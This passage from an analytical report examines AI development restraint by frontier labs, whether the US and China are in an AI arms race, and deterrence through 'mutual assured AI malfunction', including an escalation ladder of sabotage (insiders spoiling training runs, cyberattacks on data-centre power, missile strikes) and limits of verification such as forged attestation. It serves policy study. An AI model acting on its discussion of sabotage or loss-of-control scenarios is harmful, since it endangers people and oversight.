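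Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and that he mentioned Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His reply directly challenges the security-dilemma account, because there is no dilemma if each company can take the time it needs without suffering for it. Meta's delay supports him only if the company gave up something it would have preferred to keep.

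OpenAI matched the part of the plan on outside evaluators, which was the easiest to match. Evaluators need not slow a company down much, and two rivals can admit them without agreeing on a pace of development. Even so, thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice two months later. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend. He called six weeks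 "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of the six to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American developers lead Chinese ones. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

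This is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, since Anthropic did not wait for an accident or for its rivals. It also went further than its own policy seems to have required. But its motives were probably mixed, because protecting model weights from theft also protects a valuable product. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be costly. If they welcomed it, the delay is a weak example of Kydd's costly signals.

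Observers had already questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company's June proposal came only days after it had reportedly filed to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The later delay is some evidence against that view, though Anthropic had also kept releasing models. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

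OpenAI replied within hours. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company echoed the call for guardrails. According to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A proposal for future limits requires nothing of OpenAI now, so it does not match Anthropic's delay.

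Google appears to have continued as before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. That is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's support for a slower pace, but it doesn't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic, because Google released all four before Amodei announced the delay. Frontier models take months to prepare, so if a rival did speed up to exploit the delay, the results would probably not appear until 2027.

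Rivals have said they would accept evaluators but have largely ignored the harder step of slowing down, and there is no clear case of a company exploiting another's restraint. This fits a security dilemma, but it fits ordinary competition equally well, since a company that cared only about sales would also agree to evaluators and keep releasing products. If a company received good evidence that all its rivals had slowed down, it would slow down too if it had been racing out of fear, but would see an opportunity if it had been racing for customers.

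Anthropic may face a security dilemma over automated research. Freedom Bunker reports that the company now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Part of the gap may reflect caution about a new rule. But if Anthropic thinks the longer wait is right and will not adopt it alone, competition is shortening its wait by 46 to 76 days for each new frontier model.

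## Whether the United States and China are arming against each other in AI

A law could make every American developer wait 60 days before using a new model to develop its successors, but no law binds both the United States and China. American officials often say the two countries are in an AI race, usually when explaining why American companies should not slow down. Both countries' AI industries have grown fast, but this is an arms race only if each country is building in response to the other.

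The best evidence that one country is responding to the other is that it changes its plans after its rival does something new, and builds more than it would have otherwise. A country can also frighten its rival by restricting its access to chips, as the United States has done, but that is not a build-up.

### Scharre's tests

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race to military AI. Wallace argued that an arms race requires two or more countries to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Their defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, growth is above 10 per cent and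 can reach 25.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race about rivalry and capabilities but clearly failed the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most investment in it was private and had nothing to do with weapons.

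Wallace's test gives a less clear answer now. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of the three years to 2025, which is above his normal range but below his threshold for a race. In January 2026 President Trump called for an American military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 50 per cent more than in 2026. That increase would easily exceed the threshold, but the money would pay for ships, missiles and much else besides AI, and a race requires rapid growth by both countries. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, little more than 1 per cent of its total request. This category includes drones, so the figure is not directly comparable with Scharre's.

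A defence budget is also a poor measure of military AI, because it records only what the armed forces pay. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. If a company spent $50 billion developing a model and the armed forces paid $200 million to use it, the defence budget would include only 0.4 per cent of the cost. Battleships did not have this problem, because only navies bought them. Scharre was right that private investment makes "arms race" a poor name for the whole industry, but it also means that low military spending is no longer much evidence of low military capability.

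His comparison of AI with electricity has also weakened. It still fits most uses of AI, but a model that can break into well-defended computer systems is closer to a weapon than any AI product on sale in 2021 was.

Scharre's own alternative, that the two countries faced a security dilemma over military AI even without a race in spending, has held up best. Suppose one air force lets machines decide when to fire because they react faster than people. Its rival may feel forced to do the same, and both governments then have less control over a war. Automating that decision need not cost much, so a test based on spending could miss it.

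Haste can also lead armed forces to skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* goes further than Scharre and describes arms-race dynamics as already observable. Smaller wars let countries test military AI and show others what works, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. One country's success could plausibly change another's plans this way, but these wars are better evidence about drones and targeting software than about the frontier models that companies build.

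### What Washington fears and what it has done

The most explicit American proposal for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The top one of its 32 recommendations in November 2024, according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Washington has not publicly set up such a programme. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It aims to speed up scientific research by using AI with the national laboratories' data and computers, rather than to build AGI. The commission's priorities also shifted, and its 2025 list of recommendations began with a new federal body for economic statecraft, as ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations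 for US Congress* reports. But the commission still expected large rewards for the leader. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its view that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy".

In practice, the United States has left AI development to private companies and used export controls to hold China back. The controls first targeted individual Chinese firms, then widened to cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. The largest single step came in October 2022.

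Washington later agreed to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. A month after they wrote, Washington tightened export controls again. The Italian news agency AGI's *Chip Nvidia, l’esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026) describes a rule under which a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power on American chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

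One fear behind the rule is that China will use American chips for military purposes. The commission's 2026 report says that China's armed forces want Nvidia's best chips for weapons, command systems, targeting and logistics, because Chinese chips are still inferior. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission also believes that China still has much less computing power, mainly because of the controls. But Reuters found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips despite the controls.

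Another fear is dependence on Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November report in which members of the House of Representatives call this a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, 60 per cent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure could overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market if OpenRouter's customers are unusually keen to compare prices, or understate it because it leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines.

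Trump's statements about AI in September 2026 were mostly about winning. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that he dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, objected that China had already refused to slow down and that the United States could not check any promise China made, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

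These statements show that American leaders believe there is a race, or find it useful to talk about one, but not that any American company bought more chips because of China.

### What Beijing fears and what it has done

China's published AI plans are mainly about its economy. In 2017 the central government set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption and aims for more than 70 per cent take-up of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence.

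Chinese officials talk more about being excluded than about losing a race. They accuse the United States of holding back Chinese companies so that it can monopolise the industry. The Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who objects to any AI rules that would lock in the current leaders' advantages.

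In The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese leaders are less afraid of AI escaping human control than of people in China using it to organise a movement against the Communist Party.

President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. But his government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the government sees these calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

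Amodei's September essay gave Beijing some reason to think so. He defended the chip restrictions and wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they could slow down. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, as The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* notes. A Chinese official could fairly read the plan as asking China to help preserve that lead.

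Some American politicians have the opposite suspicion. Representative Kat Cammack thinks Beijing would be happy to see Washington frighten Americans into slowing AI development. Some people in each country therefore see calls for restraint as a trick that benefits the other.

China has responded to the chip controls by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, introducing new tax incentives, and speeding up the development of Chinese chipmaking tools (Werner 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*). In May 2024 it also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Meanwhile, Chinese AI developers learnt to get more out of the chips they had by writing better software and designing models that need less computing power.

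Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal. In his three-stage roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf and finally improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. By comparison, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the one fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

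### Who has responded to whom

China's three state chip funds give a rough estimate of how much the American export controls of 2022 increased Chinese spending. The first fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and the second about 204 billion in 2019. The third, set up after the controls, was worth 344 billion. If it had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have reached about 300 billion anyway, so by this measure the controls account for only about an eighth of it. Their real share may be larger, because the United States had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the second fund, and the earlier growth may have been partly a response to that.

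A useful test of whether the United States is reacting to China came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. Trump called it a wake-up call, but Microsoft had published its $80 billion plan more than two weeks earlier. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, so they must have decided on it before the release. American companies later raised their spending, but their customers were also buying more, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to DeepSeek.

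The US response to China is easier to see in open models. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country needed more open-source models to counter China's. The House report also recommends building up a supply of American open models, which Uren thinks is one of its best ideas.

| Step | What the other side had done | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip fund of 2024 | Restricted chips and chipmaking equipment | Probably most of it |
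| Chinese models that need less computing power | Restricted chips | Partly, since cheap models also sell well |
| American data-centre plans of January 2025 | Released R1 | Yes |
| American calls for more open models in 2026 | Won American users with open models | Probably not |
| American rule on remote access in 2026 | Rented restricted chips abroad | No |

The clearest response in the table, the rule on remote access, takes capability away from China without adding any to the United States. Such a measure can still lead to a build-up. Suppose China plans to obtain 120 units of chips next year, making 50 and importing 70. The United States then blocks the imports, and China raises its own output to 90. China's AI companies have a quarter fewer chips than they expected, but its chip industry produces 80 per cent more than planned. An American official would see a rapid build-up in China's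 chip factories, while a Chinese official would see a shortage that Washington caused. Both would be right, and each would have a reason to recommend going further.

The United States and China are in a security dilemma, which has led to some build-up in Chinese chipmaking. They are not yet in an arms race in frontier AI, because there is little evidence that American developers are building more in response to China. Those developers may start to if Chinese models take many of their customers, but that would be commercial competition unless they also felt less safe.

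### A race that must be won

Such a test looks for a Chinese response that has already happened, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's concern was a future one. In 2024 he argued that China, though behind, could catch up by making good enough chips, building power stations much faster than the United States and stealing the rest from American laboratories with weak security. He expected Beijing to make an all-out effort once it understood what superintelligence would mean. He concluded that the United States had to act first, because it might be unable to make up for a late start.

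That argument for a hedge would be strong if an American programme had no effect on China. But an American crash programme to build superintelligence would give Beijing the strongest possible evidence that the technology justifies one. The commission's proposal has the same problem, since it could prompt the Chinese effort it was meant to guard against.

Supporters of this view can fairly answer that China is hostile in other ways. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* summarises the commission's 2026 findings that China has kept up cyber operations against American infrastructure despite the two presidents' summits, and that its forces are making steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027. These findings are good reasons to worry about what China would do with powerful AI, but much weaker evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence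 first.

### A race made real by talk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It could make countries less willing to cooperate and more likely to neglect safety, and it could eventually start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

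Many of those people gain from it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, points out that OpenAI has described AI as a race the United States "can and must win" when arguing about infrastructure and policy. Werner accepts that some executives are sincere but observes that China's leaders are listening too. If they came to believe that second place meant permanent subjection, they would have good reason to do whatever it took to catch up or to stop everyone else, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan.

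So far this prophecy has been self-fulfilling mostly in the United States, where politicians have taken up the language of a race and use it to argue against regulation. China's leaders have heard the same claims for years and still reject them in public. Losing access to the chips changed Chinese policy more visibly, and probably would have done so even if American officials had justified the export controls in the mildest terms.

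The view that the race is an American invention also suits Beijing, just as the opposite view suits American companies. Paraná's article appeared in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, but his argument does not depend on where he published it. Chips have roughly followed the pattern he describes, a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then persuades Washington that it needs more restrictions.

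### Growth on both sides

The remaining possibility is that both countries are mainly modernising their economies. American companies are building ever larger data centres to train the most capable models, while Chinese companies are trying to get cheap, open models into wide use. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper by the commission's staff, explains that the Chinese approach suits a country with so many factories because manufacturers that use AI produce data that can improve it, and open models let them use AI without the most advanced chips. The paper warns that even successful controls on the computing power used for training may not stop China from gaining an advantage this way.

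This account fits most of the spending. An American company with customers waiting and a Chinese manufacturer that wants to make fewer faulty parts both have reason to invest in AI, whatever the other country does.

But governments have never kept growth and security entirely apart. Scharre notes that China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and only 6 per cent in 1900, after Europe had industrialised. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A Chinese leader who knows this history could support AI in factories as a precaution against foreign domination, even if it involves no weapons. Prestige may also play a part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study by Barnhart that attributes much of the Space Race to the superpowers' desire for status.

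The evidence so far suggests that the United States and China have built up AI mainly for economic growth, although fear of each other explains most of what they have withheld. Aschenbrenner's account is better read as a warning about what could happen if either country became convinced that superintelligence was close.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Chan gives a possible reason, which is that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have so little computing power that rapid AI self-improvement seems a long way off to them.

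Alibaba's roadmap is the most direct evidence on the other side. Wu was speaking at his company's cloud-computing conference, where he had good reason to sound ambitious, and a company's goal is not state policy. But companies are doing most of the work towards superintelligence in the United States too, so it would be inconsistent to ignore a Chinese company because it is private. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

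The other evidence against their judgement is weaker. Chinese buyers have worked hard to get restricted chips, but they would also do that if they only wanted to serve customers. The armed forces want chips for weapons and command systems, which do not require superintelligence. And a government that cared only about economic growth would reject a slowdown just as firmly as one that wanted to win a race.

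A larger difficulty is that China may be holding back only because it lacks chips. Even the large site at Horinger has only a small fraction of the computing power of the biggest American site. With so few chips, China would look much the same from outside whether it wanted superintelligence or better factories. The judgement is therefore more reliable as a description of what China is doing now than as a prediction of what it would do with enough chips.

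China's intentions would be easier to judge if it had plenty of chips. If it put most of them into one or two enormous training projects, Aschenbrenner would look right. If it spread them among factories, phones and public services, the case that it wants AI for economic growth would be much stronger. The export controls keep China from having that many chips. They may be justified if they delay a dangerous rival, but they also make it harder for Washington to find out whether China is a dangerous rival.

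Rendall and colleagues' comparison with the nuclear race may also soon be out of date. By the end of 2026, American controls on AI had grown stricter and the most capable cyber models were no longer open to everyone, although the United States and China had agreed in September to hold talks on AI.

### Countries that depend on both

Most other countries cannot hope to lead in AI and worry that one of the two leaders will cut them off. The American government's June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly that could happen. An open model is a cheap hedge, because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. Swiss public universities released one called Apertus in 2025, and South Korea chose five teams that year to develop national models. The European Union announced a €20 billion plan for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Most such projects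 still rely on Nvidia, so they protect against losing American models but not American chips. Chinese open models are another option, but a country that comes to rely on new versions of them would then depend on China. These hedges are probably too small to alarm Washington or Beijing. But a new data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may attract suspicion in Washington, because a Chinese company could rent it.

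## Alternatives to matching a rival: threatened sabotage, verification and reassurance

Countries that cannot hope to lead in AI have to protect themselves without matching their rivals' progress, and the United States and China could do the same with each other. A government could threaten to sabotage its rival's AI development, agree on limits and check that the rival keeps to them, or try to make the rival less afraid. Any of these would probably be cheaper than a race, but sabotage could start a war, and inspections and reassurance work only if the rival cooperates.

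### Threatening to sabotage a rival

The best-known plan for sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It is named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

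Under MAIM, states threaten to make a rival's AI project fail, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as nuclear powers do. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would attempt sabotage anyway, since none could trust a rival with superintelligence. They want to make the threats orderly enough to prevent a war. Their plan works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance, sabotage can stop it, the threat is believable and the conflict stays small.

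### Seeing the bid

Frontier training needs data centres too large to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most AI companies are badly protected against foreign spies. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think it is the most likely route to a decisive lead and also a likely way to lose control, so even a state's allies would have reason to object to it.

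But *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a state can approach that line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on some tasks, largely with AI's help. A foreign government would struggle to tell when such help became a recursion. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, adds that a model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research too. Its developers often can't predict how much better.

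MIRI also thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line, noting that courts enforce laws with vague words such as "reasonable". But courts hear evidence before they punish anyone, while a government deciding whether to sabotage a data centre may have very little evidence.

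Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which Delaney wrote several months after his critique with Wildeford, gives this reply some support. He argues that American AI projects will probably not be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. But he also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence, so China might have excellent information about a recursion and still not think it worth stopping.

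### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. A state would begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. The final step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI. The rival could move its data centres underground, but this would be expensive and take years, and spies and saboteurs could still get in.

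MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier copy of the model if someone spoils one. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other throughout, and both continued building, but more slowly.

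Mutual delay can also favour the leader. Suppose one state is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 18 months away. If sabotage slows both to 60 per cent of their normal speed, they will need 20 and 30 months. Both gain time for safety research, but the leader will have superintelligence to itself for ten months instead of six.

The threat of a delay may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing an AI project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. If a project costs 10 and success is worth 100, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. If success is worth 1,000, that threshold rises to 99 per cent.

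Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful against a state that kept going. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose safer methods if rivals made clear that their target would be a recursion. They also doubt that any state would continue at all costs. That last claim is hard to reconcile with their reason for sabotage, which is that winning could bring total domination, because a larger prize makes a state harder to deter.

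### Making the threat believable

A state that attacked a rival's data centres would risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja instead cite the same American position as evidence that vague threats work, because no rival has tested how much damage the United States would tolerate. If they are right, their own plan has a problem, because a threat that stops China from attacking the American power grid should also stop it from attacking the power supply of an American AI project.

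Their better answer is that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. A state that expects its training runs to fail without explanation has less reason to fund them. This argument applies to covert interference with software but not to missile strikes, whose origin would be obvious. MIRI expects the covert attacks to have the least effect.

### Keeping the conflict small

Critics worry that one act of sabotage would lead to another and eventually to war. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that states would be more likely to panic without an agreed escalation ladder. They compare their plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Since they wrote, the United States and Israel have gone to war with Iran, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.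 China and the United States would have more reason to stop a conflict early than the two sides in that war, because both have nuclear weapons, but they would also lose far more if they failed.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low. But they find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. This reverses MAIM's standard case, in which a laggard attacks the leader to prevent domination. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this possibility in their reply to critics.

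CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, urges Washington to study how it could stop China if China were about to reach AGI first. The options include stealing the technology, launching cyberattacks and striking data centres, possibly before China had finished developing AGI. The United States is ahead, so such plans would protect an existing lead. They would also give Chinese officials who read them a reason to build faster and hide more.

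Leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of an attack more than its actual capabilities do. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes Burdette and Demelash's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit for the first to build it. The case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) rests on similar expectations, so persuading governments to take superintelligence seriously enough to deter rivals from building it could also make them more willing to fight over it.

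The two groups also disagree about whether to protect data centres from attack. Burdette and Demelash would spread them out and strengthen them, so that an attack would be less likely to succeed and therefore less tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them exposed, because a rival could take strong defences as a sign of a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar argument in 1972, when they agreed to limit defences against each other's missiles. Burdette and Demelash's advice makes sense once the defences are finished, but construction takes years, and a rival that expects to lose the ability to attack has a reason to attack before the work is complete.

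### When progress is hidden

A threat deters only if the other side expects to be safe when it complies, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued about nuclear strategy in the 1960s. Poor observation harms Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) most by undermining that expectation. A government that cannot tell a bid for dominance from a commercial product will attack some commercial products as well as miss some bids, so a rival that complies may still be attacked.

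Suppose that a state values winning at 100, holding back in peace at 20 and being attacked at −50, and that an attack always ends its project.

| What rivals can see | Chance of attack if the state races | Chance of attack if it holds back | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everything | 90% | 0% | −35 | 20 |
| Only some bids | 60% | 0% | 10 | 20 |
| Only some bids, and they mistake products for bids | 60% | 30% | 10 | −1 |

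If rivals miss some bids, their threat is weaker, but the state still holds back. When rivals also attack by mistake, holding back no longer protects the state, and racing becomes the better choice. In the second and third rows, this happens once an innocent state's chance of being attacked exceeds one in seven.

The premise about visibility therefore fails first, and the premises about credibility and escalation fail with it. A developer that thinks its progress is hidden has little reason to believe the threat. A state that is attacked even though it was holding back has good reason to retaliate. The claim that sabotage works still partly holds, because missiles can destroy a visible building whatever is inside it, but such attacks would hit computing used by hospitals and banks as well as by a secret project.

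MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits, but it would also make the threat of sabotage much less important, because states that could count each other's chips accurately would have most of what they need for an ordinary agreement.

### Inspection and secrecy

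In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman concluded that inspection is the main obstacle to arms-limitation agreements, which are rare even though they would save both sides money. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack or overtake it, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

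Better inspection technology can make an agreement workable even if the two sides trust each other no more than before. Suppose an agreement would save each side 10 units. A side that cheats gains 20 if nobody notices and loses 20 if someone does, so inspectors must catch cheating more than half the time. If they see only the outside of buildings, they expose secrets worth 1 but catch 30 per cent of cheating, which is too little to deter it. If they read every record, they catch 90 per cent but expose secrets worth 15, which is more than the agreement saves. A method that caught 60 per cent and exposed secrets worth 4 would deter cheating and still leave each side with a net saving of 6.

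Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. United Nations inspectors looking for hidden weapons had to investigate the security services that guarded Saddam Hussein, because those services also did much of the hiding. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on them, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of the same organisations. Saddam therefore had reason to hide his security services from the inspectors even when he no longer had the weapons.

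Anthropic or Alibaba would have a similar worry about inspections, which could reveal to a rival both its training methods and where it keeps its most valuable computers. Those locations would be useful to a state considering sabotage.

### What the proposed checks could prove

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an agreement on AI, from satellite pictures, which analysts already use, to chips that would enforce a limit themselves.

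| Check | How it works | What it could prove | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power use | Analysts measure buildings, cooling and electricity | That a large site exists, and roughly how much computing it can do | In use |
| Chip register | Makers and owners report where each chip goes | How many declared chips each party has | Companies keep sales records, but there is no international register |
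| Location check | Trusted computers time a chip's reply to a signal | That the chip is within a certain distance | Early commercial software |
| Software attestation | A chip signs a record of the software it has started | Which software a machine is running | On sale for cloud security, but weak against a machine's owner |
| Meters inside data centres | Devices record electricity and the traffic between chips | Whether the site is probably training a model or serving customers | Research |
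| Training records | The developer saves copies of a model during training, and inspectors repeat parts of the run | That a declared run happened as described | Research and small experiments |
| Limits built into chips | Chips refuse to work in large groups without permission | That those chips are keeping to a cap | Mostly designs |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal cannot travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip replies within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the computer that sent the request. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China, but not whether a Chinese company is renting it from abroad.

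Attestation comes closer to showing what a chip is doing. Cloud companies sell it to customers who want proof that nobody has tampered with their software. Under an arms agreement, however, the owner of the machine would be the one with a reason to cheat. In 2025, security researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could forge such proofs on several widely used systems.

Training records would be harder to fake. If a developer invented 5 per cent of its record, and inspectors repeated 50 parts chosen at random, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of repeating at least one invented part. But inspectors can't repeat any part without the developer's data and methods, which it wants to keep secret. The records also would not reveal a second run on chips that the developer never declared.

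Undeclared chips weaken every check that depends on a complete list of chips. If a country had the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips and inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would exceed Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Horinger site. The count is likely to be least complete for chips that buyers have already smuggled.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system to inspect companies without revealing their secrets. It could read a company's code and records and report only whether the company had broken a rule. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system, which may be as hard to verify as the company's compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja call the research on verification since early 2025 "early yet promising". Governments could start now with satellite images and a register of new chips, but methods for inspecting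 a training run without exposing its details are not ready for an agreement on which national security depends.

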